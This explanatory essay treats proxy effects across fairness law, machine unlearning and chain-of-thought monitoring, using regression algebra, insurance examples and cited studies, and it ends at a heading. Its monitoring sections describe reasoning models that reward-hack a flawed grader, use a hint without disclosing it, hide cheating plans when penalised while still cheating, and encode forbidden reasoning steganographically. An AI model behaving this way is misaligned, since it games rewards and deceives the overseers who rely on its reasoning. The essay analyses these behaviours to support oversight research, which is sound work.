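# How information a model is barred from using returns through proxies, in fairness, unlearning and chain-of-thought monitoring

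## Three ways of barring a model from information

People who build or regulate machine-learning models sometimes want a model to work without a particular piece of information. In algorithmic fairness, anti-discrimination law may forbid a bank from considering an applicant's race. In machine unlearning, a privacy request may require a company to delete what its chatbot has learned about someone. In the monitoring of AI reasoning, a developer may penalise certain content in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. In all three settings, the barred information can still affect the output because the model keeps other information that correlates with it, such as a postcode or a related fact. Each field has its own terms for this problem.

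In all three cases, *barred information* is whatever a model must not use, whether an attribute, a body of knowledge or a kind of reasoning. A *proxy* is a permitted variable, fact or expression from which a person or a model can infer some or all of the barred information.

The oldest case is a bank whose lending model gets no data about skin colour. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, imagines such a bank training a model on twenty years of data to predict which applicants will have trouble repaying. The data include postcodes, and the model learns that people from one postcode area tended to default. If that postcode correlates with racial origin, a bank that acts on the predictions will turn away people of a certain origin, even though it never recorded any applicant's origin.

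The cleanest case of making a language model forget uses invented people. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to write profiles of 200 fictional authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and trained other models on them. The task is then to make such a model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors while it still answers questions about the rest. Because the authors do not exist, the model can only have learned about them from this training.

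A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a stretch of text, the *chain of thought* (CoT), before it gives an answer. Suppose such a model is working on programming tasks and finds a flaw in the automatic scoring that lets it collect the reward without solving the task. It may write its plan to exploit the flaw explicitly in the CoT. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) cites "Let's hack" as an example. The developer can have a *monitor* read the CoT and flag the plan. A monitor is a person or another model that reads a CoT, actions or internal activity to detect specified behaviour. The developer can also bar the model from writing such plans by lowering its reward whenever one appears in the text. Monitoring alone doesn't forbid them, though a model that has learned that its CoT is being read may come under similar pressure.

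### What each ban acts on

The lender bars the model from using race by removing it from the model's inputs. Race is a *protected attribute*, a characteristic that law or policy forbids as a basis for a decision. *Fairness through unawareness* is the practice of leaving a protected attribute out of the data and counting the model fair for that reason. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) gives the usual definition, that an algorithm is fair so long as it does not explicitly use a protected attribute. In symbols, the predictor is a function $\hat{Y}: \mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{Y}$ from the permitted inputs to the outcome, and the protected attribute $A$ is not among its arguments. Any such function meets the definition, even if the permitted inputs contain redundant encodings, which are traces of $A$ in other data.

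Deleting the column for a protected attribute leaves every other column in place, along with their correlations with the deleted one. It also leaves the outcomes that the model learns to predict, which may record earlier discrimination. Lenders still have a reason to delete the column. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) explains that people often credit the practice with avoiding disparate treatment, the American legal term for intentional discrimination and for decisions explicitly based on protected attributes.

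Unlearning acts on the weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training. In the broad sense, *machine unlearning* means changing a trained model so that chosen data, facts or features no longer influence it. The material to remove is the *forget set* and the material to leave intact is the *retain set*. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to keep the term for something much stricter. Call the training data $D$, the forget set $F$ and the retain set $R = D \setminus F$. Training involves chance, so the same data can yield many slightly different models, and the comparison has to be between distributions of models. Unlearning is exact if the distribution of the updated model $\Theta'$ equals the distribution of $\Theta_R$, a model trained from scratch on $R$. It is approximate if

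$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\ \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau,$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ stands for the distribution, Dist for some chosen measure of distance and $\tau$ for a tolerance. In words, the updated model should be hard to tell from one that never saw the forget set.

Yoon and colleagues argue that much of what language-model researchers call unlearning pursues a policy about what the model should output, rather than the strict goal of matching a model retrained without the data. Some methods lower the probability of chosen answers, some scramble the model's internal activity on chosen topics, some overwrite one fact with another, and some train the model to refuse. Such a policy can be vague in ways that the strict definition is not. For example, if a model must forget that Paris is the capital of France, somebody setting a policy has to decide whether it may still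 state that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France, whereas under the strict definition the answer is whatever a retrained model would do.

Unlearning preserves what the model learned from the retain set, the data it is not meant to forget, including its general ability to draw conclusions. Users can also still type the unlearned material, or hints of it, into the prompt.

A restriction on the CoT limits what the model writes. It doesn't remove information from the prompt, the weights or the *activations*, the intermediate values the network computes as it processes text. Unless the developer also repairs the scoring, it also leaves in place any reward that made the forbidden plan worth following. Korbak and colleagues describe the CoT as a form of working memory because in the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models, a sufficiently long chain of dependent steps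 has to pass through the written text. Shorter computations don't have to. Relevant reasoning can therefore take place in the activations without being written down, or it can be written in a form that no human reader understands.

### Presence, recovery, effect, disclosure

The question "Did the ban work?" combines four separate questions, and much disagreement about particular methods arises because people answer one of them with evidence about another.

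*Presence* means that the barred information is somewhere in the model's inputs, weights or activations. *Recovery* means that somebody can get it out, which depends on who is trying. A column of postcodes carries information about racial origin even if nobody at the bank has a table of who lives where. An analyst needs the table to recover any of that information, and may then recover a great deal. *Usable information* is what a reader of limited ability can extract from a signal. Often the reader is a *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train to read one chosen property from a model's inputs or activations. A failed attempt at recovery doesn't show that the information is absent, since a better reader might have succeeded.

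The test for *effect* is whether the output depends on the information. Suppose a lender's files include first names. Anybody can guess most applicants' gender from those, and *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* notes that an algorithm could do the same internally. But if the model gives the name column no weight, the information about gender in the names doesn't affect the decision. In *CAFÉ*, Mazhar and Galhotra (2025) use a similar test to define successful unlearning of a feature, meaning one input variable. The updated model may keep information about the feature, as long as this information does not causally affect its predictions.

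Mazhar and Galhotra describe a model that predicts loan defaults from income, credit score, precise location and commuting distance. A new policy forbids the use of location, so the developer unlearns it. The *direct effect* of location is the change in the prediction when location changes and everything else stays fixed, and after unlearning it is zero. The *total effect* also includes changes that location causes in other inputs. If an applicant moves house, their commuting distance changes, which changes the predicted risk, so location still affects the prediction. Income stays fixed in both calculations because, in this example, it correlates with location only through a shared cause, so moving house does not change it.

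Under that treatment of income, location has no causal effect on the output through income, however heavily the model relies on income. But income may still let an observer guess roughly where an applicant lives, which makes it a proxy for location. Whether the model has respected the ban therefore depends on what the ban was for. If the aim was that moving should not change an applicant's result, the model complies as long as the commute is also dealt with. It may not comply if the aim was to prevent systematically worse outcomes for people from certain districts.

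*Disclosure* concerns whether the model's written reasoning, or the explanation that the affected person receives, acknowledges the information's effect. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) includes a harmless case, reliance on a hint, among the properties that a monitor might try to detect. Suppose that the prompt of a multiple-choice question contains a hint to the answer, and that the model picks the hinted option but would have picked another without the hint. If its CoT derives the answer without mentioning the hint, then the hint is visible in the prompt and affects the answer, but the CoT does not disclose it. Conversely, a CoT can mention a hint that made no difference.

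*Monitorability* is closely related to disclosure, but broader. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) adopts a definition from earlier work, "a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions". Under this definition, a good monitor might infer from a suspiciously thin derivation that the model used the hint, even if the model doesn't disclose this in its text. Like recovery, monitorability depends on both the model and its reader.

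### Residue and reconstruction

Suppose a developer makes a language model forget that Ron and Ginny Weasley, characters in the Harry Potter novels, are siblings, but a user later gets the model to state that fact. This could happen in two quite different ways.

A model may state a fact after unlearning for either of two reasons, and the user sees the same sentence in both cases. The unlearning method may have only made the model less likely to state the fact, so that the right prompt can still elicit it. Barred information that a method has only suppressed is *residue*. Alternatively, the method may have removed the fact that Ron and Ginny are siblings, but the model inferred it again because it retained the facts that each is a child of Arthur and Molly Weasley. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses this family to illustrate the problem. Barred information that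 was absent and that a model has inferred again from proxies is *reconstruction*.

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) draws a similar distinction between removing the influence of training data and suppressing content in outputs, and argues that neither can substitute for the other. Suppression without removal leaves some of the information in the model. Tests that look only at outputs will not detect it, because they cannot verify whether a method deleted the information or only suppressed it, as *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) points out for image classifiers.

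A model may still reconstruct information that a developer has removed but not suppressed. A developer could remove every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from the training data and retrain from scratch, and the new model might still draw something very like Spiderman because it had seen photographs of people in Halloween costumes. Bogen and colleagues also describe a person whose records a developer has removed by full retraining. When a user types in that person's address and demographic details, the model makes a correct statement about the person's health because it has learned from the records of similar people. This is the bank's postcode problem in a language model, and it occurs even though the retraining was flawless.

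Only reconstruction strictly involves a proxy, because residue is the barred information itself, still present in the model. More thorough erasure can remove residue, and retraining without the forget set removes it completely, where retraining is feasible. Reconstruction survives retraining because the retrained model learns the permitted facts again. Preventing it requires removing some of the information the model was allowed to keep.

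Two works on unlearning make this demand precise. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) counts a fact as deeply unlearned only if a given set of rules cannot deduce it from the facts that the model retains; a model that has lost the target fact but still allows the deduction has unlearned it superficially. Wang and colleagues give a graded version. Let $u(t)$ be the model's confidence in a fact $t$ after unlearning. A path $P$ of supporting facts is only as strong as its weakest member,

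$$C(P) = \min_{t \in P} u(t),$$

and deep unlearning of a target $e$ requires $u(e) \le \gamma$ and also $C(P) \le \gamma$ for every supporting path, where $\gamma$ is a chosen threshold. Losing one fact on each path is enough. For the Weasleys, though, one path runs through Arthur and another through Molly, so a model that forgets who Ron's father is can still get to the answer through his mother. Hiding one sibling relation costs at least two facts that nobody had asked the model to forget.

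The lender's model shows reconstruction without residue, because it never had a race column. It doesn't need to compute anything like an estimate of an applicant's race, since a weight on the postcode can have the same effect. A model that trained with a location column and later had it unlearned could show both residue and reconstruction.

### Barring the mention and barring the thing

Restricting the CoT is a poor fit for the category of barring a model from information. Withholding an attribute and unlearning a fact both aim to leave the model without the information, but a penalty on the content of a CoT usually forbids the model from mentioning something it still knows. Nobody has tried to remove the hint from the prompt or the flaw from the scoring, so the model can still use them.

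If a competent auditor finds no trace of race in a lender's model, that is good news, but finding no plan to cheat in a CoT is good news only if the model has stopped cheating. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, warn that penalties on specific content create pressure to hide a bad intention instead of changing the behaviour. A penalty could remove every plan to cheat from the CoT while the model kept cheating, leaving the monitor without the text that would have revealed it.

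Here, proxies can arise in the text of the CoT itself. If a model needs the CoT as working memory for a long computation, and a penalty rules out the plain wording of one step, the model may come to express that step in wording the penalty permits. The result can be *encoded reasoning*, also called steganographic reasoning, which helps the model but which a reader without the code cannot understand. The model then recovers the barred content from expressions that nobody thought to forbid.

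Removing the mention of something and removing the thing itself are different aims, but the difference is less clear in practice. Korbak and colleagues think it plausible, though far from clear, that some kinds of direct training on the CoT could improve the reasoning itself and not just its wording. Unlearning, meanwhile, often removes only the mention. A model that has learned to reply "I don't know" to every question about a TOFU author may still have all its knowledge of that author, which makes it more like the model whose CoT was penalised than a model that never read about the author.

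## Why a barred variable's effect survives in its correlates

A lender that deletes the race column but keeps its correlates can still discriminate by race. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes this as discrimination based on a *redundant encoding*, in which a practically equivalent test replaces an explicit test for group membership. In redlining, a well-known case, the proxy is chosen deliberately, and certain neighbourhoods are refused financial services because their residents are poor or people of colour. A proxy can also reveal group membership without anyone having chosen it for that purpose. Dwork and colleagues mention a study that predicted whether a man was interested in men from the sexual preferences of his male Facebook friends, so deleting his own answer from his profile would hardly have hidden it. They add that when a firm chooses advertisements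 from years of online activity, group membership may be "embedded holographically" in the history without anybody knowing.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) defines redundant encodings more loosely, as any ways of predicting protected attributes from other features. Redundancy is then a matter of degree, which is a problem for lawyers. Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, count proxies among five ways a firm can discriminate without intending to. In a later talk, *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* (2019), Barocas pointed out that accurate decisions often require factors that correlate with a forbidden one, and that there is no obvious level at which the correlation becomes worrying. The mathematics can't set that level, but it can show how much of the barred variable's effect remains at a given correlation.

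### The linear case

Let $Y$ be the outcome to predict, $X$ a permitted feature and $Z$ the barred variable, each measured as a deviation from its mean. Suppose that

$$Y = bX + cZ + \varepsilon,$$

where the noise $\varepsilon$ is unrelated to $X$ and $Z$. The best linear prediction of $Z$ from $X$ is $\hat{Z} = \delta X$, with $\delta = \mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)/\mathrm{Var}(X)$. Whatever this prediction misses, $U = Z - \hat{Z}$, is uncorrelated with $X$. Substituting $Z = \delta X + U$ gives

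$$Y = (b + c\delta)X + cU + \varepsilon.$$

A model that sees only $X$ can do nothing with $U$ or $\varepsilon$, so with enough data least squares gives $X$ the coefficient $b + c\delta$. The model's prediction is therefore

$$\hat{Y} = bX + c\hat{Z}.$$

The developer dropped $cZ$, and the model now contains $c\hat{Z}$ instead. The algebra is the same with many permitted features, where $\hat{Z}$ is the best linear prediction of $Z$ from all of them together.

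The $R^2$ of $Z$ on the permitted features is both the share of the variance of $Z$ that they explain, $\mathrm{Var}(\hat{Z})/\mathrm{Var}(Z)$, and the share of the effect that survives. If $Z$ marks membership of one of two groups, the average of $\hat{Z}$ differs between the groups by exactly $R^2$, because the slope of $\hat{Z}$ on $Z$ is $\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{Z},Z)/\mathrm{Var}(Z)$ and $\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{Z},Z) = \mathrm{Var}(\hat{Z})$.

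Suppose a motor insurer's policyholders in one group cost 100 euros a year more than others with the same permitted features, and the insurer deletes the group column. If $R^2$ is 0.36, which for a single feature means a correlation of 0.6, the deleted variable's effect still makes the two groups' average prices differ by 36 euros. If $R^2$ is 0.8, the difference is 80 euros. Any difference produced by $bX$ is additional and would exist even if $c$ were zero.

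These are averages. A member of the costlier group whose features are unusual for that group pays less than its average member, and someone outside the group with similar features to its members pays part of the surcharge.

An auditor who has the group column can measure the proxy effect by putting $Z$ back in the regression. The coefficient on $X$ then moves from $b + c\delta$ to $b$, and the size of the move is the proxy effect. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) applies this test, which comes from *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011), to the premiums that 34 car insurers quoted in Illinois. The usual formula for the uncertainty of the shift flagged none of the insurers, but it treats the two regressions as independent even though both describe the same fixed list of prices. A corrected formula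 found a statistically significant shift at all 34, and at 16 of them the shift was also large enough to flag. The data describe zip codes rather than individual drivers, and Huang and Hooker offer the result more as an illustration of their method than as a verdict on any company.

Nothing in the argument depends on straight lines. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, give the general form. Write $\mu(x,z)$ for the best prediction with the barred variable and $\mu(x)$ for the best prediction without it. For a variable with separate categories,

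$$\mu(x) = \sum_z \mu(x,z)\, P(Z = z \mid X = x).$$

The blind price is an average of the prices a fully informed insurer would charge members of each group, weighted by each group's probability given the permitted features. If the informed prices are 600 and 500 euros, and a driver's permitted features give an 80% probability of being in the costlier group, the blind price is 580 euros. Fitting a model to past claims using only the permitted features produces this average automatically.

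### Many weak signals

A file with no single strong proxy may still have a high $R^2$. Suppose that 10% of applicants belong to some group, and that 60% of members and 40% of everybody else have a certain habit. The habit's *likelihood ratio*, the factor by which it multiplies the odds of membership, is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so it raises the probability of membership only from 10% to about 14%.

Suppose an applicant has ten such habits, which are independent of one another within each group. The odds of membership grow from 1 to 9 by a factor of $1.5^{10}$, or about 57.7, to 6.4 to 1. This is a probability of about 86.5%.

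That applicant is unusual, because only about one member in 165 has all ten habits. A typical member has six and lacks four. Each missing habit divides the odds by 1.5, so four of the six cancel out and the remaining two raise the probability to only 20%. But with a hundred habits of the same strength, a typical member has sixty and lacks forty, and the twenty left over push the probability above 99%. Years of browsing history could easily contain a hundred weak clues.

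This result depends largely on the habits being independent. If all ten always occur together, they reveal no more than one of them does, and the probability stays at 14%. Real features fall between these two cases, so we can't tell from a list of weak correlations how much the features reveal together.

### Means and incentive

A proxy effect needs two conditions. The permitted features must carry information about $Z$, which gives the model the *means*. $Z$ must also help predict the target beyond what those features already explain, which gives the model the *incentive*. In the linear model, the first condition holds when $R^2 > 0$ and the second when $c \neq 0$.

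Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, describe a feature that meets both conditions for one attribute but only one of them for another. A life insurer's model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to genetic testing for BRCA variants, which are highly predictive of certain cancers. People join partly because these cancers run in their families, so membership is a proxy for genetic risk. If the insurer could control for genetic predisposition, membership would probably stop predicting claims. Membership also correlates with race, and African Americans would bear more than their share of the higher premiums. But controlling for race would not change how well membership predicts claims, provided that factors such as income and access to healthcare account for any racial difference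 in life expectancy. Prince and Schwarcz conclude that the insurer discriminates by proxy on genetics but probably not on race, even though its policy has a disparate impact on African Americans.

Lindholm and colleagues give a purer example, in which inferring the protected attribute would not improve the price at all. In their hypothetical insurance portfolio, one permitted feature has a correlation of 0.9 with the protected attribute and another has a correlation of 0.1. The expected claim depends only on the weakly correlated feature, while the strongly correlated one affects how much claims vary around that expectation. Leaving out the attribute therefore doesn't change the best price, despite the correlation of 0.9. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) states a general condition for this, which is that the outcome and the attribute are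 independent given the permitted features.

If the remaining features carry no information about group membership, every applicant has the same probability of belonging to each group given those features. The model therefore cannot distinguish members from non-members, and it predicts less accurately than it would with the barred column.

The incentive is the same even when it comes from past prejudice. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort applications and trained it on earlier selectors' decisions. The selectors had apparently been biased against women and people with an immigrant background, and the program reproduced the bias. Sex helped predict the target because the target was a record of prejudiced people's decisions.

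Better data can remove the incentive to use proxies. Suppose that men have more accidents only because they drive more. Once the insurer records mileage, knowing a driver's sex no longer improves the prediction. Where no such measurement is available, Prince and Schwarcz regard unintentional proxy discrimination by AI as virtually inevitable, and they expect a ban on the obvious proxies to lead the model to less intuitive ones. Their argument is legal rather than empirical, but the algebra supports it with a qualification. Deleting the postcode reduces the surviving effect exactly to the extent that it reduces the joint $R^2$, and that reduction may be large or negligible, depending on the other variables in the file.

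A fairness rule can itself lead a model to use proxies, if it requires equal outcomes across groups but bars the protected attribute as an input. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, examined methods that use the attribute during training to equalise outcomes but produce a model that doesn't take it as an input. When other features correlate with the attribute, such a model treats the groups differently through those features. It also treats members of the same group differently, since it benefits only those whose other features indicate their group. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, describe a related result for numerical predictions. If the attribute is unavailable at decision time, the most accurate predictor whose predictions have the same distribution in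 every group implicitly infers the attribute from the other features.

Some people would not call all of this proxy discrimination. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, finds that some definitions are based on statistical dependence, others on causal effect or intention. Means and incentive are statistical and require neither intention nor a causal path from $Z$ to the proxy.

### Information that only some readers can use

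$R^2$ registers only what a linear formula can pick up. *Mutual information* registers dependence of every kind. It starts from entropy, $H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log p(z)$, which measures how uncertain $Z$ is, and it is the average reduction in that uncertainty when somebody learns $X$:

$$I(X;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid X).$$

The mutual information between $X$ and $Z$ is zero only if they are independent, but it can greatly overstate what a model can exploit. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate this with encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but a reader with ordinary computing power and no key learns almost nothing from them.

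Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the reader can use. Let $f[x](z)$ be the probability that a predictor $f$ gives to the true value $z$ after seeing $x$. The uncertainty that remains for the best predictor in the family is

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](z)\big],$$

and the usable information is the improvement over predicting without $X$,

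$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Z) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid X).$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, this quantity equals mutual information. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear predictors with a fixed spread, the quantity equals the $R^2$ of $Z$ on $X$ multiplied by the variance of $Z$. The share that survived in the insurer's prices was thus the information about the group that a linear predictor could use.

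Processing a signal cannot increase its mutual information with anything else, but it can increase the usable information, as decryption does without adding data.

The choice of model family explains why capable models find proxies that weak ones miss. Suppose two yes-or-no features are independent fair coin tosses, and a person belongs to the group exactly when the two answers differ. Neither feature alone carries any information about membership. A linear model on both has an $R^2$ of zero, so an auditor who ran linear regressions would report no proxies. A decision tree with two levels identifies every member. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that the internal representations of neural networks can likewise hold much total information but little usable information when the encoding is highly nonlinear.

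Enlarging a family of predictors never makes its best predictor worse. But a model has to find that predictor from limited data, and Xu and colleagues warn that a very complex family can overfit, so greater capacity doesn't guarantee better predictions. Greater capacity can also weaken the incentive to infer the barred variable, because a flexible model may find a legitimate pattern in the permitted features and no longer need the barred variable as a substitute for it.

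Xu and colleagues also tested whether features that hide a sensitive attribute from one type of neural network hide it from other types. On three datasets common in fairness research, they trained features so that a network of a given type could not predict the attribute from them, and then had networks of other types try to predict it. The other types usually extracted more information about the attribute than the type used in training, so the training had removed only what that one type could use.

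### What full removal costs

If a developer wants no reader, however capable, to learn anything about $Z$ from the model's decisions, the decisions must be statistically independent of $Z$. For a yes-or-no decision and two groups, this means *demographic parity*, where both groups receive positive decisions at the same rate. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a lower limit on the errors of any model that satisfies it.

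Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the groups' base rates, the shares of each group whose true outcome is positive, and let $q$ be the common rate of positive decisions. A model that says yes to a share $q$ of a group in which a share $p_0$ deserves it must be wrong about at least $|p_0 - q|$ of that group, and likewise for the other group. By the triangle inequality,

$$\mathrm{Err}_0 + \mathrm{Err}_1 \;\ge\; |p_0 - q| + |p_1 - q| \;\ge\; |p_0 - p_1|.$$

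However good an algorithm's data, the two groups' error rates therefore add up to at least the difference in their base rates, so at least one group has an error rate of half that difference or more.

Suppose 80% of one group of applicants and 50% of another would repay a loan, and a lender who can foresee every repayment must approve the same share of each group. If it approves 65% of each, it rejects 15% of the first group even though they would have repaid, and lends to 15% of the second group even though they will default. Any other common rate between 50% and 80% lowers the error rate in one group and raises it in the other by the same amount, so the two rates still add up to 30 percentage points.

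If parity is only approximate, and the rates of positive decisions differ by $\Delta$, the errors sum to at least $|p_0 - p_1| - \Delta$.

Zhao and Gordon trained an ordinary neural network on 1994 census data to predict whether a person earned at least 50,000 dollars a year. The base rate was 0.310 for men and 0.113 for women, a difference of 0.197. The network's rates of positive predictions for men and women differed by 0.189, and its error rates for the two groups summed to 0.275. Zhao and Gordon then added a second network, trained to predict sex from the first one's internal features, and penalised the first whenever those predictions were correct. A moderately heavy penalty reduced the difference in rates to 0.032 and raised the summed error to 0.295. A penalty ten times heavier reduced the difference only slightly more, to 0.028, but raised the summed error to 0.360.

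These results fit the theorem, but the theorem doesn't explain the increase in error. The ordinary network's errors already summed to more than the 0.197 that exact parity requires, so the limit alone would have allowed parity without adding error. The limit matters when a model is accurate. To reach parity, a perfect predictor's summed error must rise from zero to at least the difference in base rates, while a mediocre predictor's may not have to rise at all. Here, most of the gap also closed with little added error, and the increase came mainly from closing the rest. Generali Lince and colleagues likewise consider exact parity often too rigid, and study ways to relax it slightly to gain accuracy.

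"Error" in the theorem means disagreement with the recorded outcome. If the recorded outcomes are decisions by the medical school's old selectors, a model that disagrees with them may be making better decisions.

Removing every trace of $Z$ from the output also goes further than removing the proxy effect. In the imaginary portfolio of Lindholm and colleagues, the price has no proxy effect but still violates demographic parity, because it rests on a feature that has a correlation of 0.1 with the attribute. To remove only the proxy effect, an insurer can estimate $\mu(x,z)$ with the attribute included and then average over groups with the same weights for every customer, rather than weights that depend on the customer's features. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* credits this price to earlier work by Lindholm and colleagues. In the linear model, it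 keeps $bX$ and discards $c\hat{Z}$. If the two groups are equally large, the driver whose blind price was 580 euros now pays 550, as does everyone else with the same informed prices of 600 and 500. Pope and Sydnor also propose a way to remove proxy effects and report that it preserves accuracy better than banning the contentious variables. A practical drawback of the averaging method is that the insurer must have data on the attribute it may not use.

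Even full parity protects only the groups for which it is required. Dwork and colleagues imagine an advertiser who must treat HIV-positive people at parity with the population, but who cares mainly about the subset who have AIDS. The advertiser can show the advertisement to many people with AIDS and few other HIV-positive people, while keeping the overall rate for HIV-positive people equal to the population's. The output then contains a good deal of information about AIDS even though it contains none about HIV status.

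### How far this applies to facts and wordings

The mathematics applies without change to unlearning when the barred information is a feature. Xu and Strohmer (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, look for an output $S$ that minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{C} + \lambda\, I(S;Z),$$

where $\mathcal{C}$ is the loss of usefulness for the task and $\lambda$ sets how much weight removal gets. One of their motivating cases is a recruiting model that went on favouring men after its developers had taken out explicit markers of gender, because the names of all-women colleges remained. When the request is to forget particular records, Xu and Strohmer keep the formula but give $Z$ another meaning. It now labels whether data come from the retained records alone or from a mixture that includes the forgotten ones. A low value means that an observer can hardly tell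 the two sources apart. Whether somebody could deduce a forgotten fact from retained ones is a separate matter.

Much of the mathematics applies to deduction only by analogy. The fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings doesn't vary over a population, so there is no variance for an $R^2$ to divide up. Weak proxies also accumulate, so removing one of the ten habits still leaves the applicant at 81%, whereas a path of deduction fails if a single fact is lost. The idea of usable information does carry over. A deduction, like a decryption, adds no data but makes something available to a reader who couldn't perform it, so a model that reasons better can recover more from the same retained facts. The incentive also has a different source. The insurer's model acquires its proxy weights in training because they improve its predictions, whereas a language model may not need the missing fact until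 a user asks for it.

The concept of usable information also closely fits models that put forbidden reasoning in other words. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) extends Xu and colleagues' definition from predictions to any task with a score. In its example, a text in French can be rich in information but useless to readers who know only English. The paper then defines a steganographic gap as the difference between how useful a text is to readers who can decode it and to readers who can't. Here the means are permitted wordings that can stand for the forbidden ones, and the incentive is a reward that makes the forbidden plan worth pursuing.

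The linear derivation does not carry over to a reasoning model in training, because it takes the correlation between $X$ and $Z$ as given. Postcodes correlate with race whatever the lender's model does, and an auditor can measure how strongly. But a reasoning model produces its own text, so during training it can start using a harmless phrase to stand for a forbidden step, even if the two had no connection before. Examining the language beforehand would not have revealed that proxy. The limit that Zhao and Gordon proved does not carry over either, because a penalty on wording involves no groups whose base rates could be compared. We can reasonably expect a ban on some kind of reasoning to hurt performance more when that reasoning was more useful, but this is an expectation about training and does not follow from their theorem.

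## How permitted inputs reveal a protected attribute

Researchers have known since at least 2008 that deleting a protected attribute doesn't stop a program from discriminating by it. *Discrimination-aware data mining* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2008) studied classification rules, the if-then patterns that software extracts from past decisions, such as "if the applicant lives in this district, refuse". It showed that removing every discriminatory attribute is not enough when other background knowledge is available. *Data mining for discrimination discovery* (2010), by the same researchers, gave census data as an example of such knowledge.

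Suppose a bank refused 90 of the 100 applicants from one district, and the census suggests that about 80 of the 100 belong to a minority. The bank accepted only ten people, so it refused at least 70 of the 80 minority applicants, or 87.5%. The bank's files contain nothing about ethnicity, but anyone with the census can estimate this if the applicants resemble the district's residents in ethnicity.

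Lenders still leave the attribute out, and in the United States they have legal reasons to. Regulation B, the federal rule on equal access to credit, generally forbids lenders to ask for an applicant's race or sex. Mortgages are the main exception, because mortgage lenders must collect this information so that regulators can check for discrimination. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) write in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* that most scholars have considered it both necessary and sufficient to leave out protected characteristics to avoid disparate treatment under American law, unless someone chose the other variables in order to harm a group.

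### Association and influence

Inputs that correlate with a protected attribute let a model discriminate by proxy, but the model might not use them that way. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) defines proxy use as the presence of an intermediate step in the model's computation whose result is strongly associated with the protected attribute and influences the model's output.

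Their examples use a bank that serves four zip codes, two mostly white and two mostly black. A redlining model that accepts only applicants from the mostly white zip codes meets both conditions.

A second model accepts applicants from one white zip code and one black one, perhaps because both are suburbs, and rejects those from the other two. Zip code still predicts race and determines who gets a loan. An auditor who looked only for inputs associated with race would fault this model, and so would one who looked only for the influence of zip code. But the model is checking whether the applicant lives in a suburb, which is unrelated to race.

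In a third model, the redlining is hidden. The model lends to applicants in white zip codes who are keen to borrow, but in black zip codes it lends only to those who show little interest and would probably turn the loan down. If interest is unrelated to race and half of all applicants are keen, the bank accepts 50% of each group, so comparing acceptance rates doesn't reveal that the model has sorted applicants by race.

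Datta and colleagues measure the association between a step's result $X$ and the attribute $Z$ by

$$d(X,Z) = 1 - \frac{H(X \mid Z) + H(Z \mid X)}{H(X,Z)},$$

where $H$ is entropy, as before, and $H(X,Z)$ is the entropy of the pair. The measure is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if each determines the other. Suppose the four zip codes are equally populous and completely segregated. The step "lives in a black zip code" then scores 1, and the step "lives in a suburb" scores 0. The full zip code scores 0.5, because it reveals an applicant's race but race only narrows the zip code down to two. The measure has to work in both directions because, with enough features, the whole input will predict almost any attribute, and a one-way test would condemn nearly every model.

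A step's influence is how often the decision changes when the step's result is replaced with the result for another, randomly drawn applicant. In the hidden redlining model, the decision changes half the time. A model has proxy use if some step exceeds a chosen threshold on both measures.

This definition requires access to the model's workings. Datta and colleagues proved that no definition based only on how inputs map to outputs can satisfy four reasonable requirements at once, so theirs depends on how the program is written. Their algorithm examines each sub-expression of a decision tree or regression. They leave it to people to judge whether a proxy use is acceptable. They point out that American law does not treat a voluntary characteristic such as hairstyle as a proxy, even if it correlates highly with race.

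### Simple and complex proxies

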